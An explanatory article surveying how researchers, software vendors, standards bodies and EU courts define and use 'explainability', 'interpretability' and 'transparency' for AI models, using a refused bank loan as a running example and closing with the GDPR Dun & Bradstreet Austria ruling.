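# How industry uses the words "explainability" and "interpretability", and how explanations of AI models get misread

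## What do "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" mean in AI?

Explainability, interpretability and transparency refer to how well people can understand how an artificial intelligence (AI) model works, or why it gave a particular result. Programmers were already adding explanations to rule-based "expert systems" in the 1980s. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern field of explainable AI, or XAI, to a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA launched in 2016. Companies now use the three words to describe their products, and the words also appear in laws, but researchers have never agreed on what any of them means.

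### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose a bank refuses a loan based on a model's prediction of whether the applicant will repay. The model is a rule, fitted to the records of past borrowers, that makes this prediction from facts about the applicant, which practitioners call features. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists some features that the American credit-scoring company FICO has used, including the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio, the number of late payments and the number of accounts in good standing. In the broadest sense, an explanation is any output that someone offers as an account of how a model works or why it gave a result. If the applicant asks for one, the bank could send four quite different things.

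It could send the scoring table itself. Suppose the table awards points for each of those features and approves anyone with 60 or more. This applicant got 10 points for young accounts, 15 for a debt ratio of 45 percent, 5 for a record with three late payments and 20 for the accounts in good standing, for a total of 50. Anyone can add up the points to check the result, or work out the decision for a different applicant. A model that a person can follow directly is called an interpretable, or glass-box, model. FICO has cited interpretability as its reason for building credit models with logistic regression, which essentially weights the features and adds them up.

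Now suppose the bank's model combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. Nobody can follow such a model directly, so the bank runs a separate program on it afterwards and sends the applicant a list of feature scores: debt ratio −0.31, late payments −0.22, account age −0.09, good standing +0.12. This list is a feature attribution. The best-known methods for producing one are SHAP and LIME, which use different calculations to divide the result among the features. The list is also a post-hoc explanation, meaning one that a separate method produces afterwards for a model that people cannot follow directly.

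In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for anyone to comprehend or kept secret by its owner. In the second sense, even a simple scoring table is a black box to an applicant who never sees it. Afroogh and colleagues also say that opacity depends on the observer, since a model can be clear to its developers and obscure to everyone else.

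A third possible answer is: "Had your debt ratio been below 30 percent, we would have approved the loan." This is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the inputs would have had to differ to change the result. With the scoring table, the applicant can check it (the lower ratio earns 30 points instead of 15, and the total becomes 65). With the several hundred trees, software has to search for it. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) describe counterfactuals as one of the few kinds of explanation with a precise objective, which is to find the smallest change that alters the prediction. They add that a counterfactual can match the model perfectly and still be useless, for instance if it requires the applicant to be older.

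Finally, the bank could send a page describing the system in general, with no information specific to this applicant. The page would cover what data the system used, how accurate the model is for different groups of people, and where it tends to fail.

The four answers also differ in scope. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) uses "local interpretability" to mean knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. Global interpretability means knowing the general patterns, such as which features govern how galaxies form. The feature scores and the counterfactual are local, the descriptive page is global, and the scoring table is both. A local explanation may not apply to the next case. For example, Lipton notes that moving a single pixel in an image may produce a very different saliency map, which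 highlights the parts of the image that most influence a result.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Any of these answers might satisfy the applicant, whether or not it is true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its result, and plausible if it convinces people. It can have either quality without the other.

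Suppose the bank trains a text generator on its loan officers' past letters and has it write a reason for each refusal. The reasons will sound right because the generator learned to imitate the officers' letters, but nothing ensures that they match the reasoning of the model that refused the loan. Jacovi and Goldberg use a generator of this kind as their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, they write, a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario".

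Readers cannot catch the problem by reading carefully because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, if they understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need it. Sheh and Monteath (2026) similarly warn in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that people given an explanation may have no way to tell whether it is "introspective", meaning that it comes from the decision process itself, or a "post-hoc rationalisation".

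An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it misrepresents the model, so measuring those decisions doesn't show whether the explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the model more when it was right and do better at their task, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

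Reproducing a model's answers is not enough to explain it, either. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could match most of the predictions with a rule about race. That rule might predict the first model's outputs quite accurately, but it would be a false account of how the first model computes them, because that model uses only age and criminal history.

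Most explanations are only partly faithful to the model. A post-hoc explanation approximates the model and loses information, so someone who looks hard enough can nearly always find a case where it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. Sufficient faithfulness is hard to establish because the available tests measure different things, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that one method can pass some tests and fail others. Rudin is more critical of approximate explanations, and argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary.

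The scoring table avoids this difficulty, as long as the decisions really are made with it. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns weights to the words of a text. Some researchers took these weights as a built-in explanation until others questioned whether they faithfully reflected how the model reached its output.

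### The research definitions

In a 2016 essay, Lipton complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton concluded that interpretability had "no formal technical meaning" and used the word to cover both transparency, which answers "how does the model work?", and post-hoc explanation, which answers "what else can the model tell me?"

Lipton describes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the entire calculation in reasonable time, decomposable if each part has a plain meaning, and algorithmically transparent if its training procedure has provable properties. An applicant could work through the bank's small table by hand, and each row has a plain meaning. With ten thousand rows, the rows would still be meaningful, but no applicant could work through the table. Lipton does not consider linear models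 or decision trees inherently interpretable, because a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain a system, or to present it, "in understandable terms to a human". This is probably the most natural definition, but it depends on the word "explain", and the two researchers concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". The definition also leaves open which human has to understand, and a list of feature scores may make sense to a bank's data scientist but not to a loan applicant. Doshi-Velez and Kim knew that much of the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed a programme of testing, ideally with real people doing the real task.

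Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on philosophy and psychology and treats the two words as synonyms: "I equate 'interpretability' with 'explainability'." Both mean "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", a definition Miller takes from earlier work by Biran and Cotton. Giving an explanation is one way to help an observer understand the cause, and choosing a simpler model is another. Miller does separate explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe how it was reached. If the bank writes that heavily indebted borrowers often default, it has justified the refusal, but it has explained the refusal only if the model based its decision on the applicant's debt.

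Rudin distinguishes interpretable models from explanations of models. An interpretable model is one whose builders constrained its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the subject. There "can never be a single definition" beyond that, because a short list of features helps in some fields and not in others. In the usage Rudin criticises, an explanation is a second model built to reproduce most of what a black box does. Rudin thinks the word "explanation" misleads people and would prefer "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Rudin also argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, but one can use the distinction without accepting that argument.

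Many researchers accept neither. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, which makes the literature very difficult to follow, "even for us".

Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, surveyed 58 papers, most of them surveys themselves. They quote three definitions that conflict with one another. One makes explainability the broader concept, covering "all actions to explain", with interpretability as a property related to an explanation. They propose instead that explainability provides insights to a particular audience to meet a need, and that interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience already knows. The feature scores would then belong to explainability, and we would have to ask each applicant whether they are interpretable.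 Saeed and Omlin call their distinction "not ideal", but it usefully includes the reader, whom Rudin's vocabulary mostly leaves out.

The usages come apart if one imagines the bank announcing that its loan model is interpretable.

| Usage | What the bank's claim would mean | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| The two words mean the same | People can understand why the model refused someone, by whatever route | Miller; Jacovi and Goldberg |
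| Explainability is the wider word | Little about the model itself: interpretability is a property related to an explanation | An earlier survey that Saeed and Omlin quote |
| Interpretability is the wider word | Either people can follow the model, or a post-hoc method yields useful information about it | Lipton |
| Interpretability is for models, explainability for post-hoc methods | The model is the scoring table, or something about as simple | Rudin; Moshkovitz and colleagues |
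| Interpretability is how well the audience understands | The applicant, or whoever else the explanation is for, can make sense of it | Saeed and Omlin |

### Disagreement in 2026

Research published in 2026 shows little sign that usage is converging. Moshkovitz and nine colleagues, including Rudin, keep Rudin's division between interpretable models and post-hoc explainability. But to count papers on explainability, they also had to search for "interpretability", because some researchers use that word for post-hoc analysis. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11 percent of the papers formally defined an explainability objective, while 77 percent proposed a new method. The researchers checked just 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent of them,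 so the figures are approximate, but errors at that rate could not account for the gap between 11 and 77 percent.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) opens with the sentence "Interpretability aims to explain the behavior of deep neural networks." Rudin treats deep neural networks as the standard example of a black box, and does not count explaining them after the fact as interpretability. A large research community uses the word as Orgad and colleagues do. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies what the individual parts of a trained network compute, and almost all of that work is post-hoc.

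*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses interpretability for the structure of a model and explainability for how well that structure maps onto existing scientific knowledge. The loan table would be interpretable whatever its point values, and explainable if those values agreed with what lenders know about default. Saeed and Omlin instead tie knowledge of the subject to interpretability. Gambhir and colleagues also argue that, in general, "explainable-but-not-interpretable models do not exist", because one has to understand some part of a model before relating it to anything. In Rudin's vocabulary such models are common, since any black box with a post-hoc explanation is one. Gambhir and colleagues say that their definitions match common usage in the AI community, but these disagreements show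 how little common usage there is.

Applied researchers often define these terms in a paragraph and don't discuss them further. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) uses "interpretability" for a model's internal mechanics and "explainability" for a reason given after the fact for a specific output. Its system produces written justifications at each intermediate step and ends in a decision tree, but the paper states that it does not evaluate the quality of those justifications. By its definition, a system can therefore count as explainable even if no one has checked whether its reasons are faithful to how it produced the output.

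Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, sorts the literature into three groups. Some researchers think a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable, others hold that explainable models are interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable, and the rest use the words interchangeably. Zhong then adds another pair of definitions, in which interpretability is the understanding an observer can derive and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account. Afroogh and colleagues, who are hostile to most post-hoc work, argue that the ambiguity lets its defenders stay "strategically flexible" when critics press them. They offer no evidence for this accusation about motives beyond the ambiguity itself.

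"Transparency" has drawn less attention and is no clearer. Lipton uses it to describe how a model works. Afroogh and colleagues do too, and treat a transparent model as the same thing as a glass box, in which an observer can trace the whole path from any input to the decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), which is about software that reads tissue slides, uses the word for whether developers have disclosed enough for others to scrutinise, reproduce, monitor and govern the system. Its examples are public documentation of the model's design, its performance for different subgroups and its known failures. It cites Lipton as a source for this usage, although Lipton's levels of transparency all describe how a model or its training works, not what developers disclose. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information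 Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers frequently use "transparency" as a synonym for "explainability".

A bank that uses a model made of several hundred decision trees could meet the pathologists' definition of transparency by publishing a thorough page about the model, but it would have to replace the model to meet the definition used by Afroogh and colleagues.

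## How do people and products in industry use these words?

The people who build and sell models have only partly agreed on how to use "explainability" and "interpretability". In the most detailed interview study, two-thirds of the interviewees connected explainability with a model's outputs and two-thirds connected interpretability with its internals, yet nearly half called the words interchangeable. Software companies agree even less. Several sell the same kind of feature scores under different names, and IBM has published two accounts of interpretability that are hard to reconcile.

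### Interviews with practitioners

For *What Do People Really Want When They Say They Want "Explainable AI?"* (2020), Brennen, of In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, conducted 40 interviews and two focus groups over nine months to learn how people in government and industry understood explainable AI. Brennen found that inconsistent terminology was getting in the way of discussion, and that the label "explainable AI" covered several uses, including debugging a model, understanding its bias and building trust in it.

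These uses call for different outputs. In the loan example, an engineer debugging the model needs to see which inputs caused its error in an unusual case, while someone checking for bias needs patterns across thousands of applicants. A loan officer deciding whether to rely on the model may want neither, and might learn more from a page about where it tends to fail. Brennen found that the tools of the time served some of the three uses better than others. Brennen's seven-page paper presents initial findings, so it is better evidence that the different uses exist than of how common each one is.

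Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, asked 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German, to define explainability. (They also interviewed two doctoral students but excluded them for having too little industry experience.) Five practitioners defined it in terms of transparency and trust. Six called it a way to understand how a system reaches its decisions, and some of them added that it helps developers debug. A few spoke of insight into the model, such as how particular features affect its predictions. One, who designs systems for self-driving cars, said it was about "safety requirements not to [be] biased against humans".

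Several of these answers describe the purpose of explainability without defining it. One practitioner said that it "contributes to establishing trust in new applications", which is an effect people hope explanations will have. The bank's text generator, trained to imitate loan officers' letters, could also establish trust without being faithful to the model. A team that used this answer as its definition could therefore satisfy it with a wrong explanation.

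Habiba and colleagues compared the answers with five definitions from research papers and found those definitions generic. They argue that practitioners define the word more specifically, according to their role, their system and their audience. The audiences did vary, with seven of the 14 practitioners thinking of engineers, six of end users, and one of both. Job titles seem to matter less, since the eight data scientists in the group gave definitions that fell into three of the study's four categories.

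There was also little agreement on how to put the word into practice. Habiba and colleagues record "no standard practices" for eight of the participants, although they report elsewhere in the paper that two of those eight use SHAP. Seven participants complained about the lack of standard approaches, and ten had trouble explaining models to people without technical training. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals, and showed them slides about explainable AI just before each interview, which may have shaped some of the answers.

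### Practitioners were more consistent than researchers

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 people about both words. All of them worked on natural language processing, software that handles text, for instance to detect hate speech or match résumés to jobs. The researchers contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 expressed interest, and found one more through a referral. They held the interviews over Zoom between December 2023 and September 2024. The interviewees worked in nine countries and had two to ten years' experience.

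The paper is inconsistent about how many of the interviewees were practitioners. Its sample description and list of interviewees give ten people from industry and five from universities, but its limitations section gives nine and six. One of the ten was a data scientist at a start-up's research lab, which may account for the difference.

Seven of the 15 interviewees said that people could use the two words interchangeably. Ten tied explainability to a model's outputs, "regardless of the model's inner workings and process", as one university researcher put it. Ten tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its internals. At least two people must therefore have called the words interchangeable and also tied explainability to outputs. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because people can swap two words in most conversations and still associate them with different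 things when an interviewer asks for definitions.

On the majority usage, the bank's list of feature scores belongs to explainability, and interpretability requires looking inside the several hundred trees. This resembles Rudin's division between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations, except that Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that people can follow, while these interviewees used "interpretability" for knowledge of a model's insides, however complicated the model. One of them mentioned understanding "how model's weights are updated", but an engineer can know exactly how training updates a neural network's weights without knowing why the network refused a particular loan.

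Dhaini and colleagues found that the practitioners they interviewed used simpler and more consistent terms than the academic researchers did. This is roughly the opposite of what people often assume, which is that researchers define their terms and industry blurs them. Packt's textbook section *Understanding the difference between interpretability and explainability* says that "most practitioners don't make any distinction" between the two words, and that many academics reverse the book's definitions.

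This is easy to believe, because someone who has read Lipton, Miller and Rudin has met three incompatible usages and has to choose among them, whereas practitioners may learn their vocabulary from a few tools. Every practitioner in the study used SHAP or LIME. But the finding rests on comparing nine or ten practitioners with five or six researchers, and the published counts pool the two groups, so readers can't tell how large the difference was. Dhaini and colleagues also sought people with experience in explainability, who probably use these words more carefully than the average data scientist does.

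The interviewees used the terms consistently, but 11 of the 15 (73 percent) said that their methods were not sufficient for their goals. They wanted explanations that were faithful to the model and easy to understand, but they had trouble evaluating the ones they got, because the field has no agreed tests and seldom has a known correct explanation to compare with. They also described problems with ambiguous terminology, computing costs, poorly maintained software and clients who could not follow explanations that the experts found clear. Dhaini and colleagues caution against generalising from percentages in a sample this small.

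### Different names for the same scores

Many companies get their explanation tools as part of a larger platform for building and running models. If the bank produced its list of feature scores on each of the main platforms, the list would have a different name in nearly every platform's documentation.

Azure Machine Learning would put the list under "model interpretability". Microsoft also calls such scores "feature importance" and "explanations", and describes interpretability by the questions it helps to answer, such as why a model made a mistake. The main tool for tables of data trains a second model, called a surrogate, to imitate the predictions of the bank's model, and then applies SHAP to the surrogate instead of the original. Microsoft describes such surrogates as "intrinsically interpretable", but the one in this tool is LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. In Rudin's vocabulary,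 the bank would be using one black box to explain another.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses the word "explainability". Its *Model Explainability* describes SageMaker Clarify, a tool that produces SHAP scores, which AWS calls "feature attributions". It describes an explanation as the answer to a "Why" question that helps people understand the cause of a prediction. AWS's *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values* goes further. In its example about college admissions, the scores help determine "how responsible each feature was" for the decision on a particular student.

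But an AWS guide, *Machine learning model interpretability with AWS* (Akinfaderin, Chasse and colleagues, 2022), puts the same scores under interpretability. The guide states that "there is no standard definition of what it means to explain a model". AWS's *Overview* of the method adds that there is no universally accepted definition of an interpretable model either. AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. AWS's *Clarify availability change* directs people to the open-source SHAP library, which Clarify uses to compute the scores.

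Google Cloud's main term is "explainable". Its *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes feature-based explanations, which are scores like the bank's, and example-based explanations, which are the stored examples most similar to the current case. Google illustrates the second kind with a model that mistakes a bird in silhouette for a plane. If the most similar training pictures are all silhouettes of planes, the developer knows to collect more silhouettes of birds. A bank that advertised "explainable AI" because it used this product could be giving its staff either a list of scores or the records of a few similar past borrowers.

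Two articles on IBM's website define the words differently. In *What is AI interpretability?*, McGrath and Jonker connect interpretability with a model's inner workings and explainability with the reasons for its outputs, much as Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees did, but they also list SHAP and LIME as interpretability methods. *What is explainable AI?* (2023) defines interpretability as Miller did, as how well someone can understand why a decision was made, and says that explainability "looks at how the AI arrived at the result". A customer who wants to know how a model arrived at a result therefore needs interpretability according to the first article and explainability according to the second.

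IBM's product manual, *Configuring explainability*, uses "explainability" for SHAP and LIME scores and for counterfactuals. For a classification model, IBM shows users the three features that most favoured a prediction and the three that weighed most against it. If the model uses 40 features, that view omits at least 34 of them.

IBM's article *What is AI transparency?*, by Jonker, Gomstyn and McGrath, says that transparency helps people access information about how a system was created and how it makes decisions. This covers both Lipton's sense of the word, which concerns how a model works, and the pathology researchers' sense, which concerns what its developers disclose.

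Smaller, specialised vendors use the words no more consistently. H2O.ai sells Driverless AI, a program that automates much of the work of building a model. Its *MLI Overview* (MLI stands for "Machine Learning Interpretability") calls the SHAP scores that users can download "reason codes", lenders' term for the stated reasons behind a decision. *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page* describes the "interpretations" on an "explanations page". The company's product page, *H2O Driverless AI*, also lists disparate impact, a measure of whether a model's outcomes differ between groups of people, under interpretability. The program also has an interpretability setting which, at 7 or above, makes it select fewer features and use simpler transformations of the data. H2O.ai therefore uses "interpretability" both for restrictions on how the software builds a model and for charts it draws afterwards.

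FICO has used "explainable AI" for two of the four answers that the bank could send its applicant. It says that fitting a complex model to the data and then converting it into a scorecard "produces explainable AI". The scorecard is an interpretable model, like the bank's scoring table. But FICO's *Explainable AI Breaks Out of the Black Box* describes the company's "own Explainable AI" as a tool called the reason reporter, and compares it to LIME. The title of a FICO presentation, *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable* (Nalborski, 2025), makes sense only if the two words mean different things.

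Some vendors mix these terms within a few lines. DataRobot's *SHAP reference* presents SHAP as a response to a dilemma between accuracy and "explainability", then describes the values as measuring "feature importance", which people use to "interpret" predictions. Red Hat's *What is explainable AI?* acknowledges that people often use explainability and interpretability interchangeably, "which can lead to confusion".

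### Warnings about the scores

The names would do less harm if every vendor told its customers what the scores cannot show. Google Cloud comes closest to doing this. Its *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that a score applies to one prediction and may not reflect the model's general behaviour. A high score means that the model uses a feature, but doesn't establish that the feature is related to the outcome in the real world. Nobody can judge from the scores alone whether a model is fair or of good quality. The scores also depend on the baseline, the reference case the software compares the prediction with, and may change significantly if the customer picks a different one.

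Microsoft recommends the same kind of scores for finding out whether a model relies on "healthy features or merely false correlations", for uncovering possible sources of unfairness and for completing regulatory audits. It gives no comparable warning, so a customer who reads only Microsoft's documentation learns how to use the scores but not about this limit. The two companies do not quite contradict each other. Scores might show that a loan model relies heavily on postcodes, which would be a good reason to investigate it for discrimination, but they wouldn't show whether the model is fair.

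Microsoft also lists "fairness" among the desirable properties of SHAP. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players, and "fairness" means that each player gets a due share. A bank employee worried about discrimination could easily take the word to mean that SHAP treats applicants fairly, or certifies that a model does.

The limitations listed in IBM's manual are technical. They concern sample sizes, default settings and column names, which must not contain an equals sign. McGrath and Jonker mention that different methods can give different explanations of the same model, but in a general article that someone configuring the product may never open. The manual lists one supported metric for explanations, "global explanation stability", which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely new explanations resemble an earlier one, so an explanation that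 was wrong in the same way every month would score 1.

The AWS guide on interpretability says "we advise you not to trust feature importance scores without verification" and warns that misinterpretations can lead to poor business decisions. The Clarify pages on explainability and Shapley values describe the same kind of scores without this advice, although the Shapley values page explains that the software has to approximate them. A customer's chance of seeing the warning may depend on whether they searched for "interpretability" or "explainability".

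The table lists the terms that each set of documentation uses, and the documentation's date. The comparison of limits covers only the four large platforms.

| Documentation | Names for the scores | Meaning given to the words | Stated limits on what the scores mean | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure Machine Learning | Model interpretability, feature importance, explanations | No formal definition of either word | None | Undated |
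| AWS, SageMaker Clarify | Model explainability, feature attributions | An explanation answers a "Why" question about a prediction | None | Undated; closed to new customers from 30 July 2026 |
| Akinfaderin and colleagues, AWS guide | Model interpretability, feature importance, attributions | No standard definition exists | Scores can mislead and need verification | February 2022 |
| Google Cloud, Vertex Explainable AI | Feature-based explanations, feature attributions | No definition of interpretability | Scores cover one prediction, depend on a baseline, and cannot establish fairness or real-world relationships | Limitations page: Google Cloud copy of 4 September 2025 |
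| McGrath and Jonker, IBM article | Post-hoc interpretation methods | Interpretability: inner workings. Explainability: reasons for outputs | Methods can disagree | Undated |
| IBM, article on explainable AI | Explainable AI techniques, feature attributions | Interpretability: grasping the cause of a decision. Explainability: how the AI arrived at it | None | 29 March 2023, updated 26 February 2026 |
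| IBM, product manual | Explainability, local and global explanations | Explainability reveals which features contribute to an outcome | None; technical limits only | Undated |
| H2O.ai, *MLI Overview* | Machine Learning Interpretability, reason codes | Interpretability covers "interpreting and explaining" results | Not compared | Undated |

### Why the usage varies

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) argues that the words remain unsettled because the several communities that use them want different things. It quotes an official British report on AI whose expert witnesses used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability", sometimes interchangeably. The report settled on a fourth word, "intelligibility".

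According to Preece and colleagues, developers use both "explainability" and "interpretability" and mainly want to test, debug and improve their systems. Theorists, who study how neural networks work, prefer "interpretability". The paper's third community, ethicists, includes lawyers, journalists and policy-makers. They also use "intelligibility" and "legibility", and they want assurance that a system is fair and that someone is accountable for it. Users need help deciding whether to act on a result, or have to justify having acted on it. At the bank, this group would include both the loan officer and the applicant. Users write very little of the literature on explanations, so its definitions mostly come from other people.

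Preece and colleagues connect these aims to software engineering's distinction between verification, which checks that a system was built right, and validation, which checks that it was the right system to build. They suggest that developers and theorists care more about verification and so favour explanations drawn from inside the model, while users and ethicists care more about validation and value post-hoc explanations. They make this claim "at risk of overgeneralising" and base it on the literature and their own membership of several of these communities, not on a survey.

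The interviews support part of the argument. Brennen's three uses match three of the communities quite well, with debugging for developers, bias for ethicists and trust for users. The motives that Dhaini and colleagues recorded fit less well. They classed the motives of nine of the ten industry interviewees at least partly as justification, meaning that the interviewees wanted reasons that would build trust or satisfy the law. Debugging came up less often, although it should have been the most common motive if developers mainly want explanations for quality assurance.

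Developers seem to take on the needs of the people they work for. An interviewee from an AI consultancy wanted explanations "to remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients". In interviews by Habiba and colleagues, three practitioners said they often got requests for explainability from customers, and four described it as a legal or regulatory requirement. The same data scientist might use SHAP both to find a bug and to reassure a client, and call both uses explainability.

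This makes it hard to assign one meaning to each group of people. *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems*, based on interviews with professionals who had experience of building or using AI, concludes that the concept of a "stakeholder" is misleading because the interviewees filled several roles at once. Preece and colleagues had allowed for some of this overlap, giving the example of a criminologist who builds a prediction tool, uses it in research and worries about its effects on society. The meaning seems to depend more on the task than on the group, which would also help explain why eight data scientists could define explainability in three different ways.

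A vendor has to serve all of these tasks with one product. According to FICO's *Explaining analytic models*, the person responsible for lending decisions must trust the model's behaviour, regulators may need it in a mathematically precise form, and the analyst who creates the model must understand it fully. A refused applicant needs a ranked list of reasons. FICO discusses all of this as "explainability". A narrower word would describe each output better but appeal to fewer buyers. The documentation doesn't show whether any company chose its words with that in mind.

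Some of the variety may come from the names of the underlying software. Microsoft's dashboard uses a package called Interpret-Community, and its documentation uses the word "interpretability". AWS built Clarify's scores on SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", and called the feature "explainability". The pattern isn't reliable, since H2O.ai offers SHAP scores under "interpretability", but customers who learn the words from a product may be picking up a usage that began with how a programmer named a package.

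The word "explainability" covers the needs of several groups, but organisations generally put engineering priorities first, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Brookings also reports that explainability has largely failed to meet the needs of users and affected communities. A bank could therefore call its loan model explainable, and its engineers would agree, even if the applicant had received no explanation.

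## What do standards and laws mean when they ask for an explanation?

Standards bodies define "explainability" and "interpretability", but the best-known American definitions are roughly the reverse of how most practitioners use the words. Laws mostly avoid both words. They require a particular organisation to give a particular person reasons or information, usually so that the person can act on it, for instance by disputing a refusal. The bank's list of feature scores could supply most of what American law requires of a lender, but it would probably fail the European tests if sent on its own.

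### The official definitions

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary guidance for companies from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It uses "explainability" for a representation of the mechanisms by which a system works, and "interpretability" for the meaning of the output, given the system's purpose. In the framework, explainability covers how a system made a decision, interpretability covers why it did so and what the decision means to the user, and transparency covers what happened.

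Most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed used "interpretability" for what goes on inside a model, which NIST calls "explainability", and used "explainability" for the model's outputs. This isn't an exact reversal of NIST's terms, because NIST's "interpretability" includes what an output means to the person using it, which the interviewees' definitions mostly left out.

Suppose the bank buys its loan model from a supplier, and its lawyers use "explainability" in the contract in NIST's sense. The bank expects an account of how the several hundred trees reach a decision. The supplier uses the word as most of the interviewees did, and delivers a tool that prints feature scores for each applicant. If the contract says "interpretability" instead, the bank expects guidance on what an output means for a loan officer, such as how often borrowers with that result default, but the supplier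 sends a technical file on the structure of the trees. In either case, both sides could approve the work in good faith before anyone noticed the mismatch.

An earlier NIST report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is more useful for a contract because it separates qualities that a single word combines. Under the first principle, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The intended audience should be able to understand these reasons, and they should accurately reflect how the system works. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. The first principle doesn't require the reasons to be correct or intelligible, so the text generator that imitates loan officers' letters would satisfy it but fail the accuracy requirement, which is close to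 what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness.

The international vocabulary standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. This is much closer to the interviewees' usage than to NIST's. A supplier could cite it to support using feature scores as explanations, at least for readers who can understand them.

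*Explaining the black box* (2020) finds no precise definition of explainability in law or ethics. It quotes an expert group that the European Commission set up to advise it on AI, which uses another word, "explicability". The group's principle of explicability covers transparent processes, open communication about what a system can do and what it is for, and decisions that can be explained to the people they affect.

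| Source | Explainability | Interpretability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2023 framework | How the system works | Why it gave an output, and what the output means to the user | What happened |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | The important factors behind a result, in a form people can understand | No separate entry | Making appropriate information available to those with a stake |
| Most interviewees in Dhaini and colleagues | Reasons for outputs | The model's internals | Not asked |

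Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) argue in *Bridging the Transparency Gap* that researchers in explainable AI treat algorithmic transparency as an end in itself, whereas in regulation it is one of many means of protecting wider values. The kind of explanation a law requires therefore depends on what the recipient is supposed to be able to do with it.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The most thoroughly litigated duty to explain is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a computer makes a decision on its own that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, Article 15(1)(h) lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun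 & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in court papers as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that CK was not creditworthy enough. CK asked how the company had reached its score. Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data about CK "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court held that this was not enough, but the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the judgment, saying the company had already provided the information it owed.

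CK went back to court to have the judgment enforced, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the company should hand over. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the six months before and the six months after, so that CK could check all this. The court particularly wanted verification because the information CK had received, including a score, indicated very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had found that CK could not afford €10 a month.

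The EU Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful". The equivalent word suggests "useful" in the French, Dutch and Portuguese versions of the regulation, "relevant" in the Romanian, and "important" in the Spanish and Polish. The German and English words can mean either that the information is intelligible or that it has some value. The Court decided that these senses complement one another. It then considered the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. The Court reasoned that people cannot do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

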